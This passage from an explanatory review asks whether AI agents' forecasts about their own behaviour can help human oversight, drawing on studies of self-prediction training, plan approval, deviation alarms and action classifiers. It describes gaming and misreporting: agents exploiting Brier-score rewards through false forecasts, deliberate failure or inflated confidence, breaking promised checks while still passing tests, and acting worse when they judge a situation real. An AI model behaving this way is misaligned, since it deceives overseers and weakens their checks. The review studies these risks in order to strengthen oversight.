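| Model | Forecast–behaviour correlation before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
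|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

After training, all four models predicted themselves better, but their behaviour had also changed. Blandfort and Pawar stress that a trained model partly describes how it behaved before training, but in their figures only Qwen's forecasts fit the old behaviour better than the new. Llama's behaviour changed most, and its forecasts fit the new behaviour much better than the old. Its forecasts and answers depend on the same weights, so training may have changed both together.

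The correlations also don't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. If a model's forecasts were accurate and its rate then fell by 15 points in every category, the old forecasts would still correlate perfectly with its behaviour, but each would be 15 points too high. The researchers trained for only one round, so the table doesn't show whether repeated training would converge.

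Both this study and Zeng's used adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to a model whose original weights stay the same. An engineer might therefore avoid the problem simply by switching the adapter on to ask for a forecast and off before the work begins. The agent would then behave as it did when the researchers measured it, but it would lack the trained self-knowledge while it worked.

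### Narrow gains

The improvements did not carry over broadly to the nine evaluations of misbehaviour, bias and ability described earlier. Forecasts of demographic bias improved, but partly because the training made the models more typical. On this evaluation, the correlation for Gemma's forecasts rose by 0.41, while the correlation for forecasts based only on other models' behaviour rose by 0.12. The second increase required no self-knowledge, so the difference of about 0.29 may be specific to Gemma.

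Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 questions about single responses. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its forecasts of its general tendencies hardly improved (the correlation was 0.18 before training and 0.19 after).

The researchers suggest that this is because a model's network may already contain information about the response it will give when it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information. But no single prompt makes the network represent how often it gives in across hundreds of situations, so the model has to memorise the rate as a fact. The researchers propose to test this conjecture by checking whether a simple classifier can predict a model's rates from its internal activity.

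### Do the two training studies disagree?

Zeng and colleagues measured the correct answers once, before training. They checked this choice by measuring them again at intervals as the model changed, and found no significant difference in performance. This seems to conflict with the shifts Blandfort and Pawar found.

However, one of the two tests compared scores obtained with old and refreshed answers, while the other compared behaviour before and after training. Many small changes in behaviour would leave a yes-or-no answer the same. If a hint changes a model's answer in 90% of samples before training and 70% afterwards, the correct answer to "Would this hint change your answer?" is still yes, but a forecast of 90% would now be 20 points too high.

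Zeng and colleagues also trained differently, mainly using reinforcement learning on varied questions, which may disturb behaviour less than supervised training on one kind of number. But their paper lists the refresh test among its supervised experiments, so the test may not be much evidence about the main results. Adapters alone cannot explain the difference because both studies used them.

Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that their training changed behaviour in at least one model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 try to provoke unsafe behaviour in 100 scenarios. The trained versions of GPT-OSS behaved worse on average than the original, even when the attacker had no access to the model's self-reports. Unchanged self-prediction scores are therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour has not changed. However, their benchmark measures each trained model's behaviour afresh,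 so its results already account for any shift.

### Forecasts that influence their outcomes

A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Suppose an agent gives a probability *p* that it will skip the full test suite, and the true probability after it makes this forecast is *f*(*p*). Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

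(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

The first term is the error in the forecast, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast. If *f* is constant, the agent can reduce only the first term, and it does best by forecasting honestly. If the forecast influences the outcome, the agent can also reduce the second term.

Suppose the agent reads its own forecast as it works, and its chance of skipping the test suite is 20% plus half of whatever it predicted. If it predicts 40%, it skips the suite 40% of the time, so the forecast is accurate and scores 0.24. If it predicts 0%, it skips the suite 20% of the time and scores 0.20. Lower scores are better, so the agent gets its best possible score from the inaccurate forecast of 0%.

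Some forecasts can be self-fulfilling. An agent might persist with a hard bug after predicting a 90% chance of success, but give up easily after predicting 10%. If it then succeeded 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, both forecasts would be accurate and score 0.09, so the score would not reward the agent for choosing the forecast that makes a fix more likely.

An agent can also improve its score by becoming more predictable. If it skips the suite in 40% of runs, a forecast of exactly 40% still scores 0.24 on average. If it always runs the suite, or never does, it can get a perfect score of zero.

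In the worst case, an agent would fail on purpose. Suppose it has a 60% chance of fixing the login bug, and its reward is *V* points for success minus the Brier score. An honest attempt earns an average of 0.6*V* − 0.24. Predicting failure and then doing nothing earns zero, which is more if *V* is below 0.4. For a success rate of *s*, the honest attempt pays only if

*V* > 1 − *s*

A reward of at least one point for success removes the incentive to abandon a task, whatever the agent's success rate. A smaller reward could teach the agent to abandon the tasks it finds hardest.

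The training described above mostly avoids this incentive because the researchers set the correct answers in advance, so a model can't score higher by changing how it behaves. A possible exception is the task in Zeng's training where the model writes an edit that changes its own answer, because the researchers checked those edits during training. If they checked them on the current version of the model, the model could have made the task easier by becoming easier to sway.

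The risk is greater when one reward at the end of a run covers both the forecast and the work. Researchers could score the two separately and train only the forecasting on the forecast's score. They could also compare each forecast with a rate measured over many separate runs in which the agent cannot see the forecast. An accurate forecast of 40% would then have an error close to zero, so the agent would gain almost nothing by changing its behaviour to push the rate towards 0% or 100%.

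Steering towards a forecast is welcome when the forecast describes something people want and someone separately checks the quality of the work. An engineer would be glad if an agent ran the full test suite because it had said it would. She would be less pleased if an agent waited just to make its time forecast come true, as some agents did to fill a requested time. An agent that has predicted it will identify the session store as the cause of a fault should also be free to reach a different conclusion.

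### Are language models self-predictors?

On one view, language models do something close to steering towards forecasts all the time. A model first learns to predict text, and when a harness carries out what the model writes, its prediction of the next words becomes an action. On this view, an action is something that becomes more likely because the agent expects to do it. For example, writing "I will open the session file next" makes the model more likely to open that file.

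If this view is right, training a model to describe itself differently could also change what it does, much as Blandfort and Pawar observed. But their result is weak evidence for the view, because any training that changes a model's weights can change its behaviour.

One objection is that a model that predicts the next word well can still predict its two-hundredth action badly. Another is that reinforcement learning trains a model to choose words that earn reward, so its output is no longer simply its best guess about how a text continues. The definition of an action is also too broad. Expecting to finish the repair may make an agent more likely to finish it, but finishing is the result of many actions. Nor does the definition easily cover goals that an agent pursues while thinking it will probably fail.

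The view is also hard to test if its supporters can explain any behaviour afterwards as the continuation the model found most natural. To make it more precise, researchers could give an agent a randomly chosen forecast, such as a 10% or a 90% chance of running the full suite, and present it as the agent's own. Measuring how often the agent then runs the suite would estimate *f* directly. If it ran the suite equally often in both cases, its forecasts would have no influence on that action.

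Existing evidence suggests the influence is sometimes weak. As described earlier, GPT-5 mini seemed not to act on the announcements assigned to it, and GPT-5.5 usually stopped work long before the time it had predicted.

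## Could an overseer rely on an agent's predictions about itself?

An overseer can use an agent's forecasts to find misunderstandings before work begins, but current forecasts are too inaccurate to replace checking the work. How accurate a forecast must be depends on how the overseer uses it. Even a poor forecast can help an engineer who is questioning a plan, but merging code unread because the agent was confident requires a very accurate one.

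### Sorting finished work by confidence

Kaddour and colleagues considered using agents' estimates to decide which patches from coding agents need human review. Patches with low estimates would go to a human reviewer, and the rest would be merged unread. In their tests, an average of 28% of patches were correct, but reviewing agents built on the same models gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. That share fell to 45% when the reviewing agents were told to look for bugs.

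The table applies these rates to the team's 1,000 patches and assumes the best case, in which every correct patch gets a high rating.

| | Ordinary review | Review that looks for bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad patches merged, out of 720 | 518 | 324 |
| Good patches merged, out of 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Share of merged patches that are correct | 35% | 46% |

Most of the merged patches would be bad even in this best case. With ordinary review, the team would do only slightly better than by merging everything.

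To see how accurate the ratings would need to be, let *s* be the share of patches that are correct, *a* the share of good patches that the team merges, and *b* the share of bad ones. The share of merged patches that are bad is then

*b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + *as*)

To keep bad patches to 5% of those it merges, the team can let through only about 15 of the 720 bad ones. If the agents were right 90% of the time, the team could let through 47 of the 100 bad ones and still meet that target. A mediocre forecast may therefore be good enough for a very capable agent, mainly because the agent makes fewer mistakes.

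If the team used past results to correct the ratings, most ratings would be close to the overall success rate, so nearly every patch would go to a person.

A rating from another model may not help either. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex ranked Gemini's patches less accurately than its own (an AUROC of 0.39 versus 0.55), and Gemini ranked GPT's patches about as accurately as its own. Taking the higher of the same model's estimates from before and after the work looked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, but with so few successes this could be chance.

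The record of past runs is more useful here. A team that knows only 28% of such patches work should read all of them, however confident the agent is. If 98% of patches for a routine kind of repair have worked, the team might merge them without asking for a rating. Random spot checks would keep the record up to date. In the ordinary-review example, reading 40 of the 798 merged patches would turn up about 26 bad ones.

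### Approving a plan

Approving a plan is a useful safeguard only if the engineer can recognise a bad plan and the agent follows the plan she approves. People seem to give plans more thought than other requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. A rejection may only be a request for changes, so this does not mean that 39% of the plans were bad.

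Approval rates are also weak evidence of how carefully people read plans. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) cite a deployed system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of plans. They also interviewed ten software practitioners about their own habits. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often did so because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. But one practitioner barely reviewed finished code after seeing the plan, which is safe only if the agent did what the plan said.

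A plausible plan can also make people trust a bad result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Taking part in the planning and execution helped them fix errors but did not make them better at judging when to trust the outcome. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

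Felder and colleagues tested whether a better plan format would help. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, working with either Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the agent's ordinary plan mode for one feature and Waypoint for the other. Waypoint lists the plan's assumptions, decisions and checks separately, so that the developer can comment on each. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

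The researchers traced 51 commitments that the developers had added to the plans. The agents kept 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans and 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans. The format may not be the only reason for the difference, because the commitments differed and Waypoint also told the agent to record evidence that it had completed each check.

Six of the seven commitments broken under ordinary plans were about testing, final checks or working in small increments. For example, one developer had the agent promise to compare the finished work with every requirement, but the agent never did.

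Ordinary tests did not reveal these departures. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one whose agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Another 16 implementations that agents wrote without a plan also passed.

Developers took an average of 18 minutes to review and revise a Waypoint plan, compared with 8 for an ordinary one. They were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Their extra confidence may still have been justified, since the agents kept more of their commitments with Waypoint plans.

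An engineer can judge whether an agent will follow a plan by checking how often it has followed past plans, without asking the agent. If it has followed only a tenth of its nine-step plans, that record is a better guide than the agent's assurance that it will follow the next one.

### Raising an alarm when the agent departs from its plan

Software could compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and alert the engineer to any difference. But harmless departures are very common. Agents departed from their plans in about 65% of runs, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and task collection that Oota and colleagues tested.

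Suppose that 700 of 1,000 runs depart from their plans and that 20 runs do something harmful, all of them among the 700. The figure of 20 is invented. The share of alarms that are real is then

20 / 700 ≈ 3%

The engineer would have to look into 35 alarms for each harmful run. In this example, 69% of the 980 harmless runs depart from their plans. That share would have to fall to about 2%, or 20 runs, for half of the alarms to be real.

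People may stop paying attention long before the thirty-fifth alarm. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An engineer who responded correctly to plan alarms at that overall rate would catch about three of the 20 harmful runs.

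An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default for many users. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

Coarser forecasts would produce fewer false alarms. In the login repair, the agent could forecast that it will change only the login service and its tests, and use only a test account. It could then reorder or replace its steps without setting off an alarm. Suppose agents go outside such a forecast in 50 of the 1,000 runs, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Then 36% of alarms would be real. But the alarm would miss the other two harmful runs, such as one in which the agent removes a password check from the login service itself.

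Deployed software already uses such boundaries without relying on the agent to predict them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can freely edit files in the project folder, while a classifier checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands and web requests. By default, the classifier treats only the current code repository as trusted, but users can add other services and accounts.

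The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added both, the classifier became worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This suggests that an agent's account of its own work can make oversight worse, although the test did not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the tool results.

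The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's permission. Even a rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. If a run contained 300 such actions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block would be

1 − 0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

This is as high as the share of runs that set off the plan alarm in the example above. But a wrong block does much less harm, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and the system brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm rate that would exhaust an engineer can therefore be acceptable when software handles most of the alarms.

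An agent that has read the code could still set a narrower boundary than a general rule does, perhaps by naming the five files it expects to change. Another model that had read the same code might do this equally well. None of these studies compared the two, but researchers easily could. They would have both models list the files they expect the agent to change before the run, then count how often the agent changed a file missing from each list.

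### Stopping early or asking for help

An agent that predicts failure could stop, or it could pause and ask the engineer what to do. Stopping requires a much more accurate warning because it gives up any remaining chance of success. If finishing would cost *C*, success is worth *V*, and the chance of success after a warning is *p*, then stopping pays only when

*p* < *C*/*V*

If finishing the login repair would cost $2 and a working repair is worth $50, the agent should stop only when its chance of success is below 4%.

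Asking for help can be worthwhile even if most warnings are false. If looking at a run costs $5 of the engineer's time and turning a failure into a success is worth $50, she breaks even when one look in ten prevents a failure.

Current warnings are closer to the second standard than the first. Lin and colleagues scored warnings of failure with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. On software repairs, the best of their five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 52%, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 21%. An F1 of about 50% could mean that the model caught half of the failures and half of its warnings were right.

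The savings from early stopping look less attractive once the value of lost successes is counted. Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 runs, and each failed run costs $4. Stopping early might halve the cost of the failures, saving $60, but also lose three successes. If each success is worth more than $20, the team loses money. The dollar amounts are invented, but the halved failure cost and the three lost successes are within the ranges that Lin and colleagues found. Early stopping therefore suits large batches of cheap tasks better than the login repair.

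For familiar tasks, an operator can use past runs as a source of warning. The operator could pause any run that has used twice the usual number of tokens, or use a statistical forecast. Such a forecast was more accurate than the agents' own once the work was under way. In Lin's warehouse simulation, simple extrapolation from spending so far also often predicted the remaining cost as well as the agents did, although the agents were usually better at predicting the use of storage space.

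People also step in without waiting for a warning. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. On an unfamiliar task, where neither the engineer nor the records offer much guidance, the agent's own doubts may be reason enough to pause and ask.

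### Accepting "I would not do that"

A model's denial is evidence of safety only if unsafe models make the same denial less often than safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of being unsafe after a denial = odds before × P(denial | unsafe) / P(denial | safe)

In the tool misuse tests described earlier, safe and unsafe models all made the same denial, so the ratio was 1 and the denial provided no evidence about whether a model was safe.

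A useful denial would have to be far more reliable. Suppose one model in ten would misuse a tool, and a developer wants a denial to reduce that risk to one in 1,000. Unsafe models would have to deny it only about 1/111 as often as safe models do, so fewer than one in a hundred unsafe models could deny it. The answer format also matters, because when a model gives a whole number of cases out of 100, "zero" could describe a model that never misbehaves or one that does so once in 1,000 cases.

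Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's statement that it "would not" do something should not reassure anyone. When nobody can test the model directly, they recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model or asking what AI agents in general would do, but neither is a dependable substitute. Other models' average behaviour correlated with a model's own at 0.89 for choosing wrong answers to earn points and 0.73 for lying under pressure, but at only 0.30 for blackmail and similar acts and −0.09 for breaking airline policy. Combining other models' average behaviour with the model's own forecasts did no better than using whichever of the two worked better for that behaviour.

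Testing an agent directly is more informative than asking it what it would do, but it takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 test runs with no misbehaviour. The tests must also resemble real use. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that its situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Asking a model "Would you do this?" has a similar weakness, because the model is not in the situation it is asked about.

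Developers' public reports seem to rely on measured behaviour rather than models' predictions about themselves. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* extrapolates from tests to estimate how often the model's outputs would break company policy. OpenAI has also developed a method that runs a new model on real, anonymised conversations before release. The method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Anthropic looks for harmful behaviour by placing models in simulated deployments. Such reports do not appear to include self-prediction scores as standard.

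### Reasons to ask anyway

Asking an agent for a forecast takes little effort and can be done before the agent changes anything. Even a mistaken forecast can help if it shows that the agent has misunderstood the task. Developers using Waypoint corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7 times with ordinary plans, and asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6. One of them specified that deleted bookmarks should stay recoverable for 30 days. A developer can make such a correction without believing that the agent will follow every step of its plan.

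A forecast also gives the engineer something to check later. If the agent wrote that it would not touch the customer database, the engineer can check the log to see whether it did. This works even if the forecast was a poor guess and the agent knows nothing about itself. Felder and colleagues similarly describe an approved plan as a record of what the developer allowed. They suggest asking for approval again when the plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

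The main argument against relying on an agent's forecasts is that their errors tend to favour letting it proceed. Agents are too confident of success and usually underestimate how much they will misbehave. Averaging several answers from the same model would not remove a bias that all the answers share.

Relying on forecasts can also make them worse. Suppose developers reward an agent for accurate forecasts with the Brier score, and the team merges any patch the agent rates at 70% or more. If the true chance of success is *p*, overstating it as 70% costs the agent an average of

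(0.7 − *p*)²

points. For a patch with a 28% chance, this is about 0.18 points. If training also rewards the agent by more than that for getting a patch merged, it will learn to exaggerate. At a true chance of 60%, the cost is only 0.01 points, so a very small reward for merging would be enough.

Developers could reduce this incentive by scoring forecasts only on a random sample of tasks that people review regardless of what the agent predicts. They would also need to refit any statistical correction once they start using forecasts to decide what the agent may do, because the old correction was fitted to forecasts made when nothing depended on them.
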